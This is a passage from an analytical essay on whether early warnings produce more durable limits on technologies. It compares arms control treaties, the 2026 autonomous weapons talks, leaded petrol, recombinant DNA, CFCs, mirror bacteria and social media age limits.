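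Several of the codings are doubtful, though. British troops had already fired expanding bullets in colonial wars by 1899, but European armies had not fired them at each other. *Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (University of Oxford, 2020) reports that Renic has a separate category for such cases, where a weapon is new and in use but not yet widely used. The submarine rules are hard to code because the first agreement, in 1907, came before submarines had played much part in war, and the other two came after. The *International Affairs* article calls the ban on expanding bullets remarkably successful, but Trabucco uses it to show how fragile the laws of war are when enforcement is weak.

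The four treaties on Antarctica, space, the Moon and the seabed are the biggest difficulty for this comparison. Most of the weapons they cover already existed, but hardly anyone had put them in those places. The treaties are therefore early limits on deployment, but an army gives up much less by keeping weapons off the Moon than by giving up aircraft.

Each row below changes one decision and leaves the others as they were.

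| Change to the count | Early limits that held | Late limits that held |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 9 (67%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Explosive bullets count as a failure | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Expanding bullets count as early | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Expanding bullets count as a failure | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Submarine rules count as early | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
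| The four treaties about places are left out | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| The bans on landmines and cluster munitions count as failures | 6 of 9 (67%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Combining these changes can support either answer. Counting expanding bullets as early and the two newest bans as failures gives a success rate of 70 per cent for early limits and 33 per cent for late ones. Leaving out the treaties about places, counting explosive bullets as a failure and moving the submarine rules gives 17 per cent for early limits and 83 per cent for late ones. Anyone who cites the history of arms control as proof that early limits last longer, or that they do not, is probably relying on a few such choices.

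Comparing how many years the limits lasted doesn't help much. Of the early limits that failed, the balloon ban expired after 5 years, the rule on undefended cities broke down within 11 and the ban on gas shells within 16. Of the late ones, the submarine agreement of 1936 collapsed in the war that began three years later, and the landmine rules of 1980 had plainly failed by the mid-1990s. The limits that held have not ended yet, so their age mostly depends on when states agreed them. The ban on expanding bullets is 127 years old and the one on blinding lasers is 31, but that doesn't show the first is more durable.

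### Withdrawals since 2025

The last row of the table has become less far-fetched since Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022. They mentioned that in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Finland and Ukraine had suggested leaving the landmine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and Lithuania left the convention on cluster munitions. All five countries border Russia and worry about an invasion, which mines can slow.

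The landmine ban had 164 members in 2022, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since signing it, so it would be harsh to call it a failure. The case against the ban on cluster munitions is somewhat stronger, because Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which have not signed it, have all used these weapons. But Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no member had used them and that 29 countries had destroyed their entire stocks.

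The withdrawals do suggest that early limits have one advantage, because a government that abandons them needs longer to field the weapon. Armies already know how to use landmines and factories know how to make them, so a government that feels threatened can return to them quickly. A government that left the protocol on blinding lasers would first have to develop the weapon and then find a use for it. Six withdrawals by five countries are weak evidence for a general rule, but they fit Collingridge's account of entrenchment.

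### When the limit was agreed matters more than whether it was early

The sixteen cases show a clearer pattern by period. Only one of the four early limits agreed before 1945 held, compared with all five agreed afterwards. Two of the three late limits agreed before 1945 held, as did three of the four agreed afterwards. Countries broke the early rules on gas and bombing during the First World War. No limit agreed since 1945 has been through a war on that scale, which may be why the more recent early limits have held.

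Whether a limit covers possession or only use could matter too. The agreements of 1899 and 1907 prohibited the use of certain weapons but let armies develop and store them. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint in the world wars might have been easier if armies had not started with these weapons in stock. If so, the delegates at The Hague wasted much of the advantage of being early. Hardly anyone owned a bomber in 1907, so a ban on building them would have closed no factories, but by 1932 the same proposal threatened existing air forces. The lack of a ban on possession cannot fully explain why limits failed, because the gas protocol of 1925 also prohibited only use and mostly held in the Second World War.

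States also choose which weapons to limit early, so the confounding by military value discussed earlier applies here. It probably makes early limits look more durable, because they include limits on military use of the Moon and on a laser weapon that few generals wanted. If early limits still last no longer than late ones, the case that acting early makes limits more durable is weak.

But a limit's value also depends on how much harm it prevents. The landmine ban and the laser ban have both lasted about three decades. Mines had maimed tens of thousands of people before they were banned, whereas no army had blinded anyone with the lasers covered by the laser ban. If early and late limits last about equally well, the early ones are better because they also prevent the harm that would have come before a late one.

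The count includes only limits that states agreed and leaves out the warnings they ignored, so it doesn't measure how often warnings lead to limits. A campaign that is still going on illustrates how an early warning can fail to produce any limit.

### Autonomous weapons

Organisations opposed to autonomous weapons launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. These weapons attack targets without a human decision. Some armed forces already had defensive systems that could fire by themselves, as Crootof pointed out soon afterwards, but machines that could seek out and attack people on a battlefield were still mostly a prediction. The campaign's warning about those machines was therefore early.

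The campaigners against autonomous weapons had learned from earlier cases. They described a specific danger, asked for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states had banned blinding lasers. Their attempts to shock people met the usual objection from opponents, that they were imagining a dystopia. Unlike blinding lasers, autonomous weapons also looked extremely useful. The United States regards them as indispensable for future wars and has consistently opposed a legal ban.

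Armies began using autonomous weapons while diplomats were still discussing them. The *International Affairs* article notes that Ukraine has fielded crude autonomous drones against Russia, and judges that the attempt to ban the technology in advance has clearly failed so far. In Renic's terms, autonomous weapons have moved from the stage before use to the stage of new and limited use. The moment of viability, which he thought was the best opportunity for limits, has probably passed for the simpler kinds.

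In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC asked states to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, four months before the deadline, and warned that the gap between the technology and the rules had grown (The Brussels Times, *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The mandate of the CCW's group of experts ran out in 2026, and in September the group adopted a report on autonomous weapons. In *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, Diemer (2026) described the agreement of 130 states as a first success. Critics thought the United States and Russia had removed most of its substance.

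Events in October then encouraged supporters of a treaty. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

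The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that most others support. Its review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority supported negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the following days. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they have not agreed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and nobody seemed to know what the new term meant.

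By two o'clock on Saturday morning, states were discussing a plan to "negotiate" an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead and no longer included prohibitions. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty and severely criticizes the result, but the final wording supports his account.

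The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law is enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) also described it as the foundation of an international framework, but said a binding agreement remained out of reach. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

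There is still no international limit specific to autonomous weapons, 13 years after an early and well-organised warning. This is strong evidence against the view that warning early is enough. It is weaker evidence against the claim that early warnings do better than late ones, because nobody knows what a campaign that began in 2026 would have achieved. Such a campaign would have had more evidence of harm, but more armies would already have bought the weapons.

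The *International Affairs* article is more hopeful about the long run, because an atrocity could produce the shock that campaigners have lacked, or the weapons could perform worse than the armies buying them expect. In either case, governments would have 13 years of definitions and draft rules to work with. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla offers a less hopeful explanation of agreements like the one in Geneva. He finds that states sometimes create weak institutions to save face and divert attention from stronger cooperation. Both views could hold for the next two years of talks, since a government can agree to a text to delay and its opponents can later quote that text against it.

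Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did. In October 1996, a few months after the CCW had again declined to ban mines, 75 countries met in Ottawa, and Canada challenged them to return the following year to negotiate a treaty. They had one 14 months later. The 98 states on the campaign's list outnumber the countries that met in Ottawa. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and all three are increasingly interested in autonomous weapons.

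## Civilian technologies: leaded petrol, recombinant DNA, CFCs and mirror bacteria

Military value makes it hard to judge how much the timing of a warning mattered for weapons. Most civilian technologies have little military value, but other factors complicate their history. A company may have money in the product, a government may have no legal power to stop it, and the only people who have studied the harm may work for the manufacturer.

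The first warnings about four civilian technologies came at different stages. Mirror bacteria were, and still are, only an idea. Recombinant DNA was a laboratory technique, leaded petrol was about to go on sale, and people had been using CFCs in refrigerators for about forty years.

### Leaded petrol: a warning before the first sale

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking happens when fuel explodes at the wrong moment, and preventing it let GM build more powerful cars.

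In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to an official of the US Public Health Service that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The historians Rosner and Markowitz describe the Service's response in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). One official wanted to run experiments, but the director responsible refused because they might take a year, and suggested getting the data from industry. The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, then wrote to GM's partner DuPont to ask about the danger. Midgley replied that the companies had given the question serious thought but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923.

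A year of experiments would have cost very little while the fuel had no customers. Collingridge thought technologies were easy to control at this stage, but the government did not take the opportunity because a year seemed too long.

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By late 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed to sell the additive, had obtained the right to approve anything the Bureau published. Officials avoided the word "lead" in their own letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

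In late October 1924, men making the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Of the 49 workers, five died within days and 35 others fell seriously ill, according to Rosner and Markowitz. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, counts seven deaths at Bayway and at least twelve more at the other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the sale of leaded petrol, and New York kept its ban for more than three years. Midgley, who had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the additive to reassure reporters.

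The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that civilisation depended on better motor fuel. Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, anticipated the Collingridge dilemma by 55 years when he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

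Ethyl suspended sales. Rosner and Markowitz place the announcement at the end of the conference, but the government's expert committee dated the halt to 5 May, two weeks earlier. Drivers had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol by then. The early warnings, helped by the deaths at Bayway, led to several local bans and a suspension that lasted more than nine months, but none of these limits became permanent.

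### Why the suspension ended

The committee had about seven months to decide whether the fuel was safe for the public. It relied on a study of 252 men in Ohio, some of whom had driven cars on leaded petrol or worked with it in garages for up to two years. In January 1926, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol. It also warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and that wider use might create dangers the committee had not been able to study. The committee asked Congress to pay for further research, which never happened.

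The committee seems to have been honest about what it did not know, but the seven-month suspension was too short for anyone to detect a disease that takes many years to develop.

Henderson had also pointed out at the conference that the Surgeon General had no power to forbid the fuel, or even to spend public money investigating it without a special act of Congress. If petrol had been a food, he said, the law would have given the government full authority. The national halt therefore depended on the company's consent, and the company wanted to resume.

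Kovarik found company memos showing that GM and Standard Oil knew of several substitutes for lead, including ordinary alcohol, which prevented knocking just as well when it made up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel. Their executives said publicly that nothing else would work. The conference had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but the organisers decided at the last minute that this was outside its scope. Lead cost only about a penny a gallon, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year.

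Leaded petrol does not fit easily with the view that substitutes matter more than timing. A substitute makes a limit easier only if someone with power over the product wants to use it. The companies that chose the lead additive would have lost money by switching, and no regulator could force them to.

### Forty years of research by one laboratory

A late warning should have better evidence behind it, but for leaded petrol that evidence took about forty years to appear because the industry paid for nearly all the research. Robert Kehoe, who led this research, was a professor in Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director. He taught that absorbing lead was natural, that the body could cope with it, and that the public was far below the threshold under which it was harmless. Officials used his threshold of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood to diagnose poisoning in adults until 1980.

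The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965. He had been using lead in meteorites to date the Earth, and kept finding his samples contaminated with modern lead. He concluded that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead, and that what Kehoe took for a natural level in the body was largely pollution. According to Kovarik, Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job.

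In Collingridge's dilemma, people learn more about a technology's effects as they gain experience of it. The history of lead suggests that this happens only if someone independent investigates those effects. By the time Patterson published, Americans had been breathing lead from cars for more than forty years, and the authorities had learned very little from experience alone.

### How the late limit succeeded

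American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year by the early 1970s. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the first federal health-based rule against leaded petrol. Both were new to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and got the job mainly because nobody else was free. A lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid post, and the industry sent a delegation to argue that lead was an essential part of the diet. Refiners predicted that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one did.

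Three things had changed since 1926. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the creation of the EPA had given officials the authority Henderson had asked for. Carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins converters, so new cars would need lead-free petrol anyway. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer earned anything from the additive.

The EPA issued the health rule in December 1973, after an environmental group persuaded a court to set a deadline. The rule aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980. Needleman's results on children's IQ did not begin to appear until six years later. The EPA acted on weaker evidence because it read the new law as allowing precautions without irrefutable proof of harm. The change in legal powers therefore seems to have mattered more than new knowledge, although growing evidence of lead in dust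 and soil also helped.

*Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (2026) reports that American petrol contained about 2.2 grams of lead per gallon before 1970 and less than 0.1 grams by 1987. It also reports that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and around 2000. Other countries took longer. New Zealand began its reductions 14 years after the EPA's first moves, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and the last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

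The early warning about leaded petrol failed and a late limit worked, but the limit's lateness was not why it worked. Congress could have given the Surgeon General power over fuels in 1926, which would have prevented most of fifty years of exposure. The catalytic converter is better evidence for the third position, because it gave carmakers a reason to want the limit, and nobody could have given them that reason in 1926.

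The early limits do not seem to have helped the later one either. Kovarik reports that when the industry challenged the EPA's rule in 1974, no lawyer on either side knew about the debate of the 1920s. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, *The New York Times* called it the first ban of its kind, although the paper had reported on the bans of the 1920s. Later campaigners can reuse arguments from a failed rule, as they did with the ban on explosive bullets, but only if somebody remembers the rule.

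### Recombinant DNA: scientists who stopped themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from different sources, usually to put a gene from one organism into another. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) dates the first restraint to 1971, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford voluntarily postponed some of its work. Cheaper and easier methods soon let many other laboratories use the technique.

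In 1973, scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The following year, a panel led by Berg called on researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second as experiments that used DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Nobody had fallen ill, and the panel had no way to estimate how likely the harm it feared was.

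Researchers kept to the pause. In February 1975, about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that became stricter as the suspected risk increased. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, turned these rules into binding guidelines in June 1976, three years after the 1973 vote.

The guidelines were not law, and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explains that at first they bound only scientists with NIH grants. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies agreed to comply. They worked because few laboratories could do without federal money, which is why *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts research among the easier risks to control. In 1980 Martin Cline, a Californian doctor, tried without permission to treat two patients abroad with recombinant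 DNA. The NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

Congress did not pass a law on recombinant DNA. In 1977 and 1978 members proposed measures ranging from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories. Two major bills got through committee, one in each house, but neither reached a floor vote. Scientists lobbied hard against them. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, regretted having supported the pause and campaigned against any legislation from 1975 onwards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025).

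### New evidence or a new industry?

The NIH relaxed the guidelines soon after issuing them. A revision in December 1978 removed restrictions that officials had come to regard as unnecessary. In 1980 the NIH lowered the safety requirements for many experiments with K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted most of this work. By 1982 the national committee had little left to supervise.

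The usual explanation is that scientists had learned the risks were small. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* gives this account, as does LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of his time as NIH director. Susan Wright argues instead, in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), that nobody resolved the technical problems and that governments, companies and scientists with an interest in the technique settled the matter.

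In 1977 specialists in intestinal infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and most agreed that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ by accident. Government scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The order in which the NIH loosened its rules fits this evidence fairly well, since K-12 was both the strain that scientists had studied most and the first that the NIH exempted. The NIH published its first proposals for looser rules in September 1977, five years before patients could buy insulin made with the technique.

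But the evidence did not cover all the risks and organisms for which the rules were relaxed. A strain that cannot cause an epidemic might still harm a laboratory worker, and tests on K-12 reveal little about other organisms. Companies were also pressing for changes by November 1976, when *The Washington Post* reported that drug firms wanted the rules altered. In June 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, and investors rushed into biotechnology. Several industrial countries loosened their rules at about the same time. Walters mentions this as if it supported the scientific explanation, but countries competing for the same industry would also have loosened their rules.

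Evidence probably explains why the guidelines began to be relaxed and why this started with K-12, while commercial interest better explains the speed of the relaxation after 1980. Neither the companies nor the scientists got everything they wanted. In 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

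### What the false alarm cost

Walters accepts in hindsight that recombinant DNA posed no unique danger. That makes the case useful, because the European Environment Agency's study of false alarms contained almost no early limits on technologies that proved safe. Walters estimates that the rules delayed research by two or three years at most. His estimate may be low, because he admired the committee he sat on. But scientists were making human insulin in bacteria by 1978, which would have been hard under crippling rules.

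Fredrickson was more critical of the first rules, which he thought had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Scientists could not easily show that an experiment was safe if the rules prevented them from doing it. Gans makes the same argument about AI. It applies well to recombinant DNA, although researchers got round the problem by deliberately testing the danger in secure laboratories. The 1976 guidelines also lacked a clear procedure for changing them, which the NIH had to add in 1978.

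Local rules lasted much longer than the national ones. In the summer of 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why Harvard should build a laboratory for it in a crowded city. A board of residents then studied the question and recommended stricter conditions than the NIH's.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, counts 90 communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024. The area also has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Scheffler argues that the rules helped to attract them, because a company that obeyed known rules was less likely to face sudden public opposition. The universities were also a large attraction, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed, but they did not drive the industry away.

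### CFCs: a late warning and a quick response

Midgley also helped develop the first chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in the late 1920s. They were safer than the gases then used in refrigerators because they did not burn or poison people. By 1974 manufacturers were also using them in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam, and the chemical industry was making hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year.

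That June, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about CFCs in *Nature*. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they drift into the upper atmosphere. The two chemists argued that sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. Their warning was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

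The warning about CFCs was late on the five-stage scale, because they already had an industry and many millions of users, but early in the European Environment Agency's sense, because it came long before the damage was visible. Collingridge's dilemma tends to conflate the two. A society can know little about an old technology, and it then faces both of his problems at once, with thin evidence and an established industry.

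Even so, the first limits came quickly. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, where Britain and France had large producers, only capped its production capacity and cut the amount going into spray cans by 30 per cent.

CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in refrigerators and air conditioners. Spray cans used about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, and other propellants such as butane, or a simple pump, would do the same job for less money. Many customers had stopped buying CFC sprays before the ban, and some manufacturers had dropped them voluntarily. But engineers had designed refrigerators and air conditioners around CFCs, and no replacement was ready. Uses other than spray cans kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was close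 to its 1974 level again.

### The Montreal Protocol and its substitutes

In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. But the news must have made governments more anxious to agree.

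Substitutes are the other common explanation. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for replacements in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when American regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling, since they would cost more than CFCs. It also supported an international limit that year. In March 1988, after an international panel had found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

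Substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans existed before the limit on CFCs, and many of the substitutes for other uses appeared because of it. This weakens the advice to wait for a substitute before acting. Producers had little reason to finish developing more expensive chemicals while cheap CFCs remained legal. A government can sometimes get companies to develop a substitute by announcing a limit and leaving time to meet it, but only if chemists already have a good idea of what the replacement might be.

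The treaty was also easy to tighten. Its members agreed to review it regularly as the science and technology changed, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out, by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. If the theory had proved wrong, governments could have loosened the treaty through the same reviews.

CFCs are the strongest case in this group for not worrying much about late warnings. A national ban on the easiest use came four years after the warning, and a treaty came after 13. This was possible because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements too. Many technologies lack these features. A company that sold only CFCs would have fought the restrictions much harder.

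### Mirror bacteria: a warning about something that does not exist

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, but none exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that one could be disastrous, because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. They recommended that nobody create one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

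Those who warned about mirror bacteria spoke early because they thought the capability was probably at least a decade away, which left "an opportunity to consider and preempt risks before they are realised" (quoted by GMWatch). *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of ten to thirty years. On either estimate, this is a warning at the first stage, even earlier than the one about recombinant DNA.

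Few people would lose much from a limit on mirror bacteria. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the time of the warning, describes a small field with little funding. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been working towards mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they had decided against it, and that the group does not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Because these scientists gave up work they had chosen, their decision is better evidence that the warning had an effect than a promise from people who never wanted to do the work.

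Several US funders have also confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. The Institut Pasteur in Paris, the US National Academies and the University of Manchester, among others, have held meetings on the risks. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

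Governments have done less. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* discusses the scientists' call for a moratorium alongside existing American rules on research that makes germs more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. In November 2026, Glickstein was still writing about "emerging policy discussions". Two years after the warning, restraint therefore depends on scientists and their funders, as it did for recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1975. If this restraint lasts, it will count as a limit, but nobody has yet had a strong reason to abandon it.

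### Where to draw the line

The main disagreement is about how much research to limit. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down more slowly. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes such molecules. He says in MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research, but this objection gives little reason to oppose a ban on creating the organism itself.

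Others question the danger of mirror bacteria. Perrin, a scientist, told the American Association of Immunologists that the warning should have examined more closely how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work (AAI, 2025). Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who helped write the technical report behind the warning, replied that an accident could be devastating worldwide.

People who work in or regulate the field seem unsure about mirror life. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a poll of participants at an event, in which 36 per cent did not know how risky it would be to create mirror life and nobody thought it carried no risk. On whether to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 27 per cent were in favour, 31 per cent against and 42 per cent unsure. But 80 per cent thought governments should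 already be considering rules. The audience was small and self-selected, so the figures are only a rough guide to opinion.

By the earlier reasoning about pauses, a narrow ban on mirror bacteria seems justified. Little would be lost, since NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in them, and a government could lift the ban later, whereas nobody could recall an escaped organism. A ban on the underlying research would be harder to justify, because it would deprive patients of useful drugs while the danger is still some way off. Restricting the bacteria but not the research will become harder if the remaining steps between them get shorter.

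Control of funding may also be less effective than it was in the 1970s, when the NIH and another federal agency paid for most recombinant DNA research. Walters cites figures showing that American companies spent $18.6 billion on health research in 1995, triple what they had spent nine years earlier, while the federal government spent $13.4 billion. A private laboratory that wanted to create a mirror organism would not need a grant. Voluntary restraint might therefore be enough now but not in ten years, which is an argument for passing a narrow law while there is still no company to oppose it.

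### Age limits on social media

Governments can also limit a product that billions of people already use. In November 2024 Australia passed a law against social media accounts for children under 16, effective 10 December 2025. It covers services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and companies that do not take reasonable steps to keep these children out can be fined up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026 companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Denmark and Malaysia also announced plans for age limits.

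The warnings about social media came late. When the psychologist Jean Twenge argued in 2017 that smartphones and social media were harming teenagers, Facebook already had two billion users. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so the Australian government also acted without conclusive evidence.

The law was possible partly because it exempts adults. The companies keep most of their customers, and the people who lose their accounts are too young to vote. It therefore demands much less than a ban on leaded petrol. It is also harder to enforce, since a teenager can lie about their age or borrow an account, and the number of closed accounts does not measure how many children have stopped using the services. A late limit may be easiest to obtain when it applies to one group of users or one use, as when governments banned CFCs from spray cans but not from refrigerators.

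### The cases side by side

The time from the first warning to a lasting national or international limit was about three years for recombinant DNA, four to 13 years for CFCs, and 51 years for leaded petrol in the United States. The warnings about recombinant DNA and leaded petrol both came early, so control over funding explains the difference between them more easily than timing does. Berg's colleagues depended on an agency that could withdraw their funding, while the Surgeon General had no leverage over General Motors.

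That difference is partly due to timing, though. Recombinant DNA depended on public grants because it was young, and within a decade it had investors. Leaded petrol was only slightly further along when the warning came, but a large company already planned to sell it. A civilian technology may therefore become harder to limit once somebody expects to profit from it, even before it has many users.

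| Technology | First warning and stage | Who stood to lose | Limits | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922, stage 3 (about to go on sale) | GM, DuPont and Standard Oil | Local bans from 1924 and a suspension in 1925, all temporary; US rule in 1973; last country stopped in 2021 | New legal powers and the catalytic converter |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, stage 2 (laboratory technique) | A small number of laboratories | Pause in 1974; US guidelines in 1976, looser from 1978 | Federal control of research money |
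| CFCs | 1974, stage 4 (established industry) | Chemical firms and makers of sprays and refrigerators | US ban on most spray cans in 1978; Montreal Protocol in 1987 | Cheap substitutes for sprays, and producers who could sell the other substitutes |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024, stage 1 (idea) | A few research groups | Voluntary restraint by scientists and funders | Nobody expects to profit from them yet |
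| Social media for children | By 2017, stage 4 (billions of users) | Social media companies, to a small extent | Australian age limit in 2025 | Adults keep their accounts |

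## Can an early warning speed up the technology it warns about?

A warning about a technology can advertise it. Someone who warns that an invention could destroy a city is also saying that it would be extremely powerful. Before the invention has an industry or users, the people who pay most attention may be the ones able to build it. A late warning carries less of this risk, because by then everyone knows what the technology can do. But not every warning attracts interest in this way, and nobody seems to have become keener on leaded petrol or mirror bacteria because of the warnings about them.

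An early warning might speed up a technology by attracting talented people and money. It might alarm a government into building the technology before a rival does. Or it might persuade people who take the danger seriously to build the technology themselves, hoping to be more careful than whoever would otherwise build it first. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) argues that some people who warn that AI could cause human extinction are among the industry's biggest champions.

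Nuclear weapons are a good case for studying these effects because the physicist Leo Szilard helped warn about the weapons at nearly every stage, from idea to finished bomb, and addressed several audiences.

### Szilard's attempts to keep fission secret

In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian who had recently fled to England, realised that an atomic nucleus might release two particles for each one that struck it, which could start a chain reaction. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", which is very close to Collingridge's dilemma.

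Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was considering at the time. Some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. His warning led to no limits, but it did not speed anything up either, because hardly anyone believed it.

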